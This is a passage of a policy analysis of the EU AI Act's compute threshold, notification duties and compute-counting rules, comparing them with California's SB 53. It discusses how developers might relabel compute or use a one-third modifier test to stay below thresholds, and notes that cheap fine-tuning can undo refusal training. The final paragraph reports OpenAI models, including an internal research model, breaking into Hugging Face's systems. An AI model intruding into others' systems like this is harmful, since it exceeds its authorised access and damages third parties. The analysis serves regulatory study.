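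Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP that performs as well as the best in the world. Under the guidelines, the model has systemic risk as soon as it has those capabilities, and the company has the corresponding duties, but the guidelines do not require the company to notify the Commission. The company would have to work out for itself that its model belongs to this class, which is defined by comparison with competitors' models. The broader reading of Article 52, which would require notification here, fits the text better, but the narrower one gives companies a test they can apply without evaluating everyone else's models.

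### Notifying the Commission

Before a provider starts the large pre-training run, the guidelines require it to make a first estimate of the total computation it will use, because by then it has already planned the run and reserved the chips.

Suppose a company finishes this estimate on 1 February and expects to use 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10^24 for later training, or 1.2 × 10^25 in all. Pre-training will start on 20 February and the model will go on sale in September. The company must notify the Commission without delay and by 15 February at the latest, five days before training begins, because the two weeks run from the day it "becomes known" that the model will cross the threshold. As with modified Code 3.1 for nuclear plants, the reporting party knows when the two weeks began better than the regulator does.

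In the notification, the company gives its estimated compute to two significant figures, here 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and describes how it made the estimate, including any approximations. Two figures are enough for most purposes, but a company whose estimate is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly above the threshold, would report 1.0 × 10^25, which is the threshold itself.

If the company had expected to use only 9 × 10^24 FLOP in total, it would not have to notify anyone. But it would have to keep tracking its compute during training and after release, because the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. If it decided in October to add 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and the two-week notification period would start then.

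The description of the method is the most useful part of the notification for a regulator because it shows which choices produced the compute estimate. But only companies whose own estimates exceed the threshold have to send it. A company that estimates 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP by leaving out some of its operations sends nothing, although its method is most worth checking. The chemical weapons treaty deals with this problem by requiring declarations well below the level at which inspections begin.

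The EU's rules for the wider class of general-purpose models provide a partial substitute. A provider whose model was trained with more than roughly 10^23 FLOP must keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The office can therefore ask a company that counted 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP how it reached that figure, but it would first have to suspect that the count was worth checking. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this documentation duty, under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. For those models, the company's own count also determines whether it must keep the documentation needed to check that count.

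### Contesting the classification

With its notification, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" does not pose systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The most promising argument is that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider must support this with whatever it knows about the model's abilities. Before training, it has to rely on forecasts of benchmark results, often based on how smaller models improved as their developers scaled them up. The Commission strongly advises adding details such as the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use.

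The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considers how far its compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The company at 1.2 × 10^25 therefore has a much better chance than one at 8 × 10^25. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the company a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond.

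The company's duties continue while the Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end only when it informs the company. If it rejects them, the company has been subject to the rules since its model met the condition. The main advantage of this arrangement is that a company with a weak case can't delay its duties by submitting arguments. The drawback is that a company with a strong case may have to evaluate and secure its model for months under rules that turn out not to apply.

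The European Commission also does not let a provider escape classification by pointing to safeguards it has installed or plans to install, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests. It reasons that a model with safeguards still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and reducing. This seems right. If safeguards took a model out of scope, the duty to check that they work would disappear as soon as a company promised to build them, and nobody would have to check whether they later failed. Executive Order 14110 similarly counted a model under its longer definition even if the developer had added technical safeguards.

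After an acceptance, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, or if the information it supplied turns out to have been substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

A provider that wants to argue that its model should be exempt must do so when it notifies the Commission. The act has no similar procedure for a model that was among the most advanced when its provider reported it but later fell behind. Only providers whose models the Commission designated on its own assessment have an express right to request reassessment. They must wait at least six months after the designation and give new, detailed reasons.

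### Designation when a provider stays silent

If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission may still designate its model as one with systemic risk. The guidelines describe two such cases. In the first, the model already met the condition and the provider failed to notify, so the provider's duties date back to when the model met the condition, and it may be fined. In the second, the Commission concludes from the criteria in an annex to the act that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the duties begin when the provider learns of the decision.

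The annex criteria include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. According to a European Commission FAQ, a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. A model below the compute threshold could therefore come within scope because millions of people use it or because it works for hours without supervision. The Commission can bring a model within scope on its own initiative or after an alert from the act's panel of independent scientists. Neither California's nor New York's law gives an official this power, so a highly capable model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations stays outside both.

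The Commission can designate a model only if it knows the model exists. It may notice that a provider's product performs suspiciously well for its declared size, or the scientific panel may alert it. A model that a company trains but does not release is much harder to find.

### The start of enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. According to the Commission's answers, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The procedure therefore has a short record, and much of it is not public, because providers send their notifications and arguments to the Commission and the act does not require either side to publish them.

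The act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential information. It sets no date for the first list. The list is a better guide to coverage than the number of designations, because a model needs no designation if its provider notifies the Commission and does not contest the classification. A year without designations could mean that every provider had reported its models, or that the Commission had not found the unreported ones.

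## How the choice of what to count changes a model's training compute

Whether a model reaches the European Commission's list can depend on which operations its provider counts. The provider estimates training compute from records of its chips, or from the size of the model and its data, and first has to decide which of the project's computations to include. The annex to the Commission's 2025 guidelines gives two formulas for the estimate, examples of what to include and leave out, and an error margin.

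The guidelines have probably not changed since July 2025. In May 2026 the official publication page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), listed only the text of 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from late July, gives two other dates for the guidelines, 28 April and 18 July 2026, but it describes the criteria of the 2025 text, so the dates look like mistakes. The threshold of 10^25 had not changed by April 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that month that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, and that the Commission had not committed to doing so.

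### Two ways to estimate the total

One method starts from the hardware:

C = N · L · H · U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, and H is the theoretical peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the average share of that peak that the chips reach, which is well below 100 per cent because they spend time waiting for data. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

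Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, for 1.8 million seconds, or just under 21 days. If the chips average 40 per cent of their peak, the run takes 10,000 × 1,800,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The first three numbers come more or less from an invoice, a calendar and a data sheet, but the company has to measure the share of peak, U, or forecast it if training has not begun. At 30 per cent the run would take 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, and at 50 per cent 9 × 10^24.

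One of the European Commission's own examples suggests that guessing U can lead to large errors. The Commission took 370,000 chip-hours from the documentation of an unnamed language model with 1 billion parameters, assumed 50 per cent utilisation and calculated 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the other formula, explained below, a model of that size would need to train on about 108 trillion tokens to use that much compute, but none of the other language models in the annex trained on more than 36 trillion. The chips probably ran far below half their peak speed, or the chip-hours included other jobs.

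In May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidance titled *Issue Brief*. It describes a cruder version, which multiplies chip time by peak speed and leaves out U. That would put the 21-day run at 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, two and a half times the real figure. The cruder version still works as a first screen, because a developer whose estimate falls below a threshold this way doesn't need a more accurate estimate.

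The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 · P · D

P is the number of parameters, which here means the model's weights, and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on. The 6 is a rule of thumb for the number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 10^11 parameters and 1.2 × 10^13 tokens therefore needs 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as in the hardware example. Repeated text counts each time, so D is about 10 trillion for one model in the annex that went through 61 billion tokens 164 times.

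This formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if P is 37 billion and 6 × 10^25 FLOP if P is 671 billion. The lower figure is correct because parameters that aren't used for a token add no computation. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, but they recommend the formula only for some dense models. For other models, a provider can multiply the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

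The formula also leaves out the work of relating tokens to one another, which grows with the length of text the model processes at once. The guidelines treat this work as negligible if the model has many more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens in that text, a condition any modern language model easily meets. Kaplan and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the guidelines cite for the formula, sets a stricter condition that compares the length of the text with the model's width, the number of values used to represent each token inside it. For a model with a width of 10,000, the omitted work is about 3 per cent of the total at 4,000 tokens, but about as large as the work the formula counts at 120,000. Developers usually do most of their training on shorter texts, so the error over a whole run is smaller.

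### Which operations belong in the total

The AI Act's explanatory text mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as activities to include. The European Commission adds a general rule that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", and then lists exceptions. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much wider count, because the three researchers expect developers to move work into exempt categories. California's SB 53 names only broad stages of training, such as the original run and later fine-tuning.

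| Computation | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counts | Not addressed | Counts | Not addressed |
| Training of weights later merged into the model | Counts | Counts if the developer trains the combined model further | Counts, unless the weights were free and open | Not addressed |
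| Failed runs and discarded versions | Does not count if only people learned from them | Does not count | Counts | Not addressed |
| Training of reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning | Does not count | Not addressed | Counts | Not addressed |
| Training of the parent model in distillation | Does not count | Not addressed | Counts, unless the parent was free and open | Not addressed |
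| Safety work | Testing does not count; fine-tuning does | Not addressed | Does not count if it only reduces risk | Fine-tuning counts |
| Making publicly available synthetic data | Does not count | Not addressed | Does not count, except perhaps the developer's own recent releases | Not addressed |

Where an item is "not addressed", one could argue for or against counting it. A Californian developer could say that a child model's "original training run" excludes its parent's training, which is a natural reading. It is less clear whether making synthetic data is part of the training run.

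According to the European Commission, a company that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the ten. But experiments in making synthetic data that "fail and whose results are discarded" don't count. Suppose a company tries ten ways of generating data, uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP on each and trains only on the output of the best. It could call this a selection from one large pool and count 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or call it nine failed experiments and count 2 × 10^23. The second description seems slightly better if the company compared methods, and the first if it compared samples, but which one appears to fit will depend largely on the company's own records.

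Publicly accessible data is exempt because much of the text on the internet now comes from models, and a developer that downloads it can't tell which parts do. The exemption also covers data that the developer made itself and published before training. Casper and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own exemption for open resources, and suggest that regulators count anything the developer released within, say, six months before the project began. The Commission sets no such limit. However, a developer that publishes its data also lets competitors train on it.

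For open weights, the European Commission is stricter than Casper and colleagues. A provider that starts from existing weights has to add the computation that went into them, and the guidelines make no exception for weights that anyone can download. (A separate one-third rule decides when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the provider's duties.)

Safety work is a harder case. If a company has used 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and uses another 2 × 10^23 to teach it to refuse dangerous requests, the Commission's count puts the model over 10^25. Casper and colleagues would exempt safety work so that the rule does not discourage it. They admit that the line between safety and usefulness is unclear and that developers may describe ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would require a justification that an auditor can check. The refusal training in this example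 is 2 per cent of the total, and few companies would skip it just to stay under the threshold. The exemption may therefore not be worth the work of auditing every claim.

For models without systemic risk, the European Commission uses a narrower count. A provider includes only the computation that directly contributes to updating the parameters, and can leave out the generation of synthetic data. This can keep a model below 10^23 FLOP, the level that suggests a model is general-purpose. For example, a small developer that uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP for training and 5 × 10^22 to generate private synthetic data stays below this level, although its full count is 1.3 × 10^23. A large developer cannot use the narrower count to show that its model poses no systemic risk, because the guidelines require the full count for that decision.

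### One project under several counts

A hypothetical company pre-trains a dense model with 10^11 parameters on 1.2 × 10^13 tokens. It uses 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP to generate private synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. Some of the training examples come from a parent model, which the company trained earlier with 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| What the company counts | Total in FLOP |
|---|---|
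| Pre-training alone | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| The Commission's count, with private synthetic data | 9.7 × 10^24 |
| Highest true value within the Commission's error margin | 1.26 × 10^25 |
| The Commission's count plus the parent's training | 5.97 × 10^25 |

On the Commission's count, the company is 3 per cent below the threshold and does not have to notify anyone. If it used the hardware formula and put utilisation at 42 per cent instead of 40, pre-training would come to 7.56 × 10^24 FLOP and the total would be just over the threshold of 10^25.

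Recomputation could add more operations to the total. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results during training and calculate them again later. Recomputing all of them means repeating the prediction step, which adds about two operations per parameter and token to the usual six. The chips in this project would then perform 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP in pre-training instead of 7.2 × 10^24. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude the extra operations, while Casper and colleagues object that this creates a loophole. The exclusion seems right, since a company with more memory could have produced the same model without recomputation. But anyone who checks the reported total against chip logs would find a third more operations, and would need to know that recomputation accounts for the difference.

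### The 30 per cent margin

The European Commission lets providers use any estimation method, as long as the result is accurate, in their "best judgement", to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. If a provider reports 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, the true value can be anywhere between 6.8 × 10^24 and 1.26 × 10^25. Any model with an estimate from about 7.7 × 10^24 up to the threshold could therefore have crossed it. Conversely, a provider that estimates 1.2 × 10^25 may have used only 8.4 × 10^24 and take on duties it does not owe.

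A company might deliberately exploit the margin. Suppose its engineers think the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, but it reports 9.5 × 10^24. The true figure is 26 per cent above the reported one, which is within the margin, so on a literal reading the company has done nothing wrong. That reading conflicts with the purpose of the margin, which the Commission introduced for providers that have difficulty obtaining precise figures, because these engineers already have a better figure. Providers must also document their assumptions and the uncertainty in their estimate, and the company would have difficulty justifying its report if the documentation contained both numbers. The guidelines could have prevented this dispute by requiring the provider's single best estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, by comparison, accepts only approximations that together change the total by less than 5 per cent.

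Outsiders may never hear of such a dispute. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when these discussions are not enough.

### The missing parent model

Counting the parent model's training would change the total much more than any margin of error. It would put the invented model at six times the European threshold. The European Commission excludes the parent's training without giving a reason, even though that training "contributed" to the child's capabilities. The company must still count the operations the parent performs to generate private training examples, but these are usually a small fraction of the operations used to train the parent.

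There is a decent case for the exclusion. A company that distils another firm's model often does not know how much compute went into that model. And if the parent's compute counted, a small phone model with a tiny fraction of its parent's ability would inherit the full 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the presumption would cover many models that are nowhere near the most advanced. But the exclusion can cause the opposite error, because a distilled model can keep most of its parent's ability in some areas, such as mathematics or programming, while its reported total is small.

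This matters less if the parent is on the European market, because its provider then has to report it separately. If the company keeps the parent to itself, both models might go unreported. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes essential to a product or service the company supplies. Training the child might be such a process, but a company could equally call it development. The Commission would then have to find out how capable the child was and designate it as a model with systemic risk.

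None of these totals reaches the American states' threshold of 10^26 operations. If the parent had used 1.5 × 10^26, training it would make the company a frontier developer under SB 53, even if the company never released it. The company could still argue that the child was not a frontier model and needed no report of its own.

### Seven principles and the DeepSeek example

Casper and colleagues put forward seven principles for counting:

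1. Count everything the developer spends on a project, including failed attempts and parent models.
2. Leave out open resources that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Leave out work that only reduces risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
5. Require an itemised account that auditors can check.
6. Set separate triggers for cost and compute, either of which is enough.
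7. Update the thresholds and counting rules regularly.

Their sixth principle would cover a model that exceeds either a compute threshold or a cost threshold, whereas California's SB 1047 required a model to exceed both. Human-written training data costs money but takes no computation, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation. A developer can shift between the two to stay below one threshold, but that makes the model more likely to exceed the other, which is enough to cover it when the triggers are separate.

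The first principle is the most ambitious, but counting failed runs makes compute a rougher guide to a model's abilities. Suppose two companies produce identical models, one at the first attempt and the other after four failed runs of the same size. Under this principle, the second model has five times the training compute of the first but the same abilities. Since regulators use compute as a rough guide to ability, the Commission's exclusion of failed runs is easier to defend than its exclusion of parent models. Casper and colleagues also concede that a company's shared research is hard to assign to one model.

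DeepSeek-V3's developers reported direct costs of less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues say that this figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that V3 relied on heavily for distillation, and that the true cost was "much greater".

DeepSeek's own papers support only part of this. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It confirms that an internal version of R1 produced reasoning examples for V3's post-training. In a test on an older model, such examples raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6 to 83.2 per cent. DeepSeek did use a narrow count, but it disclosed this in the report, which states that the cost covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments.

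The parent also seems to have been cheap. According to DeepSeek's first paper on R1, from January 2025, the company made R1 by training V3's own base model further. A version published in the journal *Nature* in September 2025 put the cost of that further training at $294,000, about 5 per cent of the figure for V3. The internal R1 that taught V3 may have differed from the released one, but if the two were similar, adding the parent would raise the total from about $5.6 million to about $5.9 million, because the total already includes the expensive pre-training. Only the research and failed experiments could make the true cost "much greater", and DeepSeek gave no figure for those. The example shows that a headline number can leave out a lot, but it is weak evidence about parent models.

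### Computation spent on answers

Inference compute is the computation used to answer queries, which, unlike training, doesn't change a model's weights. It doesn't count toward the EU AI Act's threshold, which covers only computation "used for its training", and SB 53's list of training activities also omits it.

This omission was small when models answered immediately. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning first, or produce many attempts and pick the best, which lets them solve harder problems. A dense model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes. The invented company's model has 10^11 parameters, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP and a 100,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10^16. Half a billion of the longer answers would use 10^25 FLOP, which equals the threshold, but the model's official total would still be 9.7 × 10^24.

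A developer can train a smaller model, let it run longer on each question and get similar results on some tasks. Adding inference compute to the total would not fix this, because the amount depends on how customers use the model. The same model might run for a second on a recipe and an hour on a proof, and a popular model would count as more dangerous than an equally capable one with few users. To find out what a model can do with long reasoning, a regulator has to test it with plenty of inference compute.

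Some inference does count toward training compute. During reinforcement learning, the model writes attempts before the algorithm scores them, and generating private synthetic data is almost entirely inference. If the company trains its next model on answers that its current one wrote for paying customers, it might argue that the computation served the customers and not the training. The European Commission's text gives little support for that argument, since it counts the operations that generate private training data, whatever else they were for.

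### Is a compute threshold hard to avoid?

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend compute as a first filter for finding models that need closer scrutiny. They argue, among other things, that the threshold is hard to circumvent, because a developer that trains with less compute will generally get a less capable and so less risky model. A developer that avoided the duty this way would be like the factory that switched to smaller deliveries and really did store less solvent.

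That holds only for a developer that actually does less computation and changes nothing else. A developer that does the same computation but classes it as exempt, as the invented company did with its parent model, ends up with a model exactly as capable as before. Tighter counting rules can address much of this relabeling, and Casper and colleagues wrote theirs for that purpose.

Hooker (2024) raises a different objection in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*: the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, since better data and methods let small models overtake large ones. For example, she compares Falcon, a 180-billion-parameter model from 2023, with the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 from 2024, which performs better. By the 6 · P · D formula, training Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, while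 training the small Llama on 15 trillion took about 7.2 × 10^23, roughly a fifth as much. Heim and Koessler could point out that the two models come from different years, and that a larger Llama 3, trained with the same methods and more compute, was better still. But a fixed legal threshold has to work across years, so Hooker's objection weakens the case for a fixed threshold more than the case for using compute as a measure.

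In September 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months before it, although GPT-5 was generally more capable. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found that post-training gave better returns and had applied a lot of it to a smaller base model. OpenAI publishes no compute figures, so this is an outside estimate, and Epoch expected the decline to be temporary. OpenAI was not necessarily trying to avoid any rule, but the case shows that a leading developer could lower its compute and improve its best model at the same time, at least once. Both models were probably well above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the difference would not have mattered there. Near SB 53's threshold of 10^26, a similar drop could determine whether a new model is covered.

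Cheap improvements to existing models are a more lasting problem. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) examines techniques such as fine-tuning and giving models tools. Most of them improved results on the relevant tests by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Casper and colleagues also observe that modest further work on a highly capable model can change its abilities substantially.

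In early 2025, *s1: Simple test-time scaling*, by Muennighoff and colleagues, described fine-tuning an open model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning that a Google model had written. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics, helped by a method that made it reason for longer, but did clearly worse on graduate-level science questions. The project combined fine-tuning, reuse of open weights, distillation and extra inference, and its own training compute was less than a hundred-thousandth of the base model's.

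The best defense of thresholds is that somebody still had to train the base model and the Google model first. This suggests that thresholds are hard to avoid for a developer that wants to be first with a new ability, because it has every reason to use all the computation it can afford. They are much easier to avoid for a developer that is content to follow, because it can reuse weights, data and methods that others paid for. A reporting duty that misses these followers can still warn a government that a dangerous ability is about to appear, but it can't produce a list of every model that has the ability.

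The European threshold also covers models well behind the leaders, and Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months. The European Commission acknowledges a duty to adjust the threshold when technology requires it. Better methods are a reason to lower it, so that it still covers models with a given level of ability, but larger training runs are a reason to raise it, so that it covers only the leading models. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members would benefit from a simple numerical rule, calls compute a stand-in until capability tests are ready.

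## What counts as one model, one developer and one release

If the invented company, whose count stands at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, trains its model further next year using another 5 × 10^23, the total rises to 1.02 × 10^25 and the company has to notify the Commission. If a customer does the same training on its own copy of the weights, neither of them has to notify anyone. Lawyers disagree about whether the company has to notify the Commission if it does the training itself but keeps the result for its own staff. The extra computation is the same in all three cases, so the duty to notify depends on what counts as one model, one developer and one release, and the developer is usually the first to decide that.

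### The model

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Any later changes made by the provider or on its behalf count as part of the same model, both before and after release. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress, merge and distil their models in overlapping steps, which makes it hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins. The draft guidelines had allowed a provider's own changes to create a new model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the final version rules this out.

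A provider therefore can't restart its count of training compute by giving an update a new name, and if the model has systemic risk, it must keep assessing that risk for as long as the model exists. But it can release new versions without a separate notification for each, if it keeps the documentation up to date.

The rule also extends the August 2027 deadline to later versions of models that were on the market before August 2025, because the Commission applies it to these models "throughout their entire lifecycle". A company that released a model in July 2025 and a far more capable version in 2026 can claim the later date for both if they come from the same pre-training run. Outsiders can seldom tell which run a product comes from. The extension looks like a drafting accident, since it may give extra time to the version that most needs scrutiny, but that time ends in August 2027.

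California's SB 53 instead requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, but does not define "substantially". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found that neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act, as it stood before its March 2026 amendment, defined which changes require updated disclosures between regular reports. A developer that releases ten updates, each scoring 3 per cent higher on some test than the one before, may consider none of them substantial, even though the tenth scores about a third higher than the model in the last report. A court ought to compare the tenth update with that model, because the report is the public's only official description of what it is using, but SB 53 does not explicitly require this.

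European providers make a similar judgement at a later stage. Companies can voluntarily follow the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code requires providers to reassess a model with systemic risk when its capabilities change materially, and Kwon and Casper point out that the provider determines what counts as material. A company can therefore decide that an update needs no new assessment, although it can't take the update out of scope.

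| What a developer does to its own model | European Commission | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Trains it further | Same model; the compute adds up | New report if the change is substantial |
| Compresses it by storing the weights less precisely | Same model | New report if the change is substantial |
| Merges it with another of its models | Compute of both counts; unclear which model continues | No specific rule |
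| Distils it into a smaller model | Unclear whether it is the same model | No report if the smaller model's own total is below 10^26 |

A merged model combines the weights of two trained models. If each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the merged model's total is 1.2 × 10^25, which crosses the European threshold even though neither original did. The provider could treat the merged model as a continuation of either original, which matters mainly if one of them is old enough to qualify for the 2027 deadline.

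The label matters more for a distilled model. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundaries of a model, which suggests that a small model distilled from the provider's own large one can be part of the large model's lifecycle. The provider would then have to cover it in the large model's risk assessment. But a small model often has a large pre-training run of its own, as the invented company's did, and such a run normally starts a new lifecycle. In that case the large model's compute would not count toward the small model's total, and the small model may fall below every threshold. Providers will prefer to treat the small model as new, and the guidelines support this reasonably well. The argument is much weaker if the provider made the small model by removing part of the large model's weights and retraining the rest.

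### The developer

The lifecycle rule applies only within the company that developed the model. When another firm modifies a model, the Commission considers that firm the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than one-third of the original model's training compute.

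If an original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third limit is 10^25, and a modifier can use 9.9 × 10^24 without meeting the test. Training on roughly that scale brings a model under the systemic-risk presumption. A second firm can then take the modified model and use another 9.9 × 10^24. It also stays below the limit, which is 10^25 if "the original model" still means the first developer's, or 1.33 × 10^25 if it means the model the second firm received, trained with 3.99 × 10^25 in total. Together the two firms have added 1.98 × 10^25, about two-thirds of the original training compute. Neither is a provider by the indicative test, though a single firm that did all the work in one project would be. The guidelines have no rule for adding up successive modifiers.

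Many modifiers will not know how much compute went into the original model, because its developer has not told them. If a modifier cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed limit. This is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, when the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, when it does not. In the example, where the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a firm that uses 5 × 10^24 is below the limit if it knows the original figure and above it if it does not. The difference is much larger for an original with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and no systemic risk, where a third of the true figure is about 90 times the fixed limit. So a modifier has good reason to estimate the figure, and to estimate high. If it puts the 3 × 10^25 model at 3.9 × 10^25, its limit rises from 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25.

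A modifier that crosses the limit has to document only its modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, so the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the duties for models with systemic risk. In 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would cross the limit and described it as primarily forward-looking.

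The one-third test misses changes that make a model more dangerous but take little compute. Fine-tuning usually takes little, and a firm might need only a small amount of it to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. The Commission's underlying criterion is whether a change significantly alters the model's systemic risk. This one could, so the firm arguably becomes a provider. The firm can answer that it is far below the one-third threshold. The Commission could still disagree, because the threshold is only indicative and the Commission promises to assess each case, but the firm's answer stands until it does.

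Company groups can use the same boundary. Suppose a parent company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and its subsidiary adds 2 × 10^24. If the subsidiary acts on the parent's behalf, the total for the model is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the parent must notify. If the subsidiary is an independent modifier, the 22 per cent it added to the original compute is too little to make it a provider, and neither company has to notify. The guidelines do not mention affiliates. The Commission decides case by case who has modified a model, and control of the weights may be an important factor. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface and never holds the weights, this factor suggests that the developer is the one modifying the model. It would also count against treating a subsidiary as an independent modifier if its parent controls the weights it works on.

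SB 53 mentions affiliates only when it adds up revenue. Its definition of a frontier developer, as the California Department of Technology reproduces it, depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use". Two companies that contribute 7 × 10^25 operations each to one model have made a frontier model of 1.4 × 10^26, yet each can argue that it has not itself used 10^26. A parent and its subsidiary could argue the same, much as a state can split an exercise by giving each part its own commander. The wording does not settle the question, and a court might well find that each partner in a single training project used all of the project's computing power, or that their joint venture did.

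This wording gives a sensible result for firms that start from openly released weights. A firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^24 has a frontier model on the natural reading, because the total includes the original training run. But the firm itself used only 10^24, so it is probably not a frontier developer. It would not meet the European one-third test either.

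The Commission is clearer about who provides the original model. The provider of an open model is whoever uploads it, not the website that hosts it. If a company has a contractor build a model and then markets it, the company is the provider. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually the coordinator but sometimes the consortium itself. If a developer supplies its model only outside the EU and has excluded the European market "in a clear and unequivocal way", a company that builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe becomes the provider, though it may know very little about how the model was trained.

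### The release

According to the European Commission's published answers, a model is placed on the EU market when it is first supplied there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A copy on one customer's servers is enough, even if the public has no access. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, the American developer Anthropic restricted its model Claude Mythos to vetted partners because it can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. If even one of those partners received it in the EU as part of Anthropic's business, that legally counted as a release.

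Use inside the developer's own company is much harder to classify. In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that a company may keep a model to itself permanently. Kwon and Casper say internal use deserves attention because internal versions often have fewer safeguards and may be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Outsiders also get none of the signals that customers and researchers provide after a release.

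The question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later reported that a research model it used only internally had "the broadest confirmed role". Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, published on the legal website Lawfare, that companies cannot assume unreleased models fall outside the AI Act. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also on Lawfare, that the break-in was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be.

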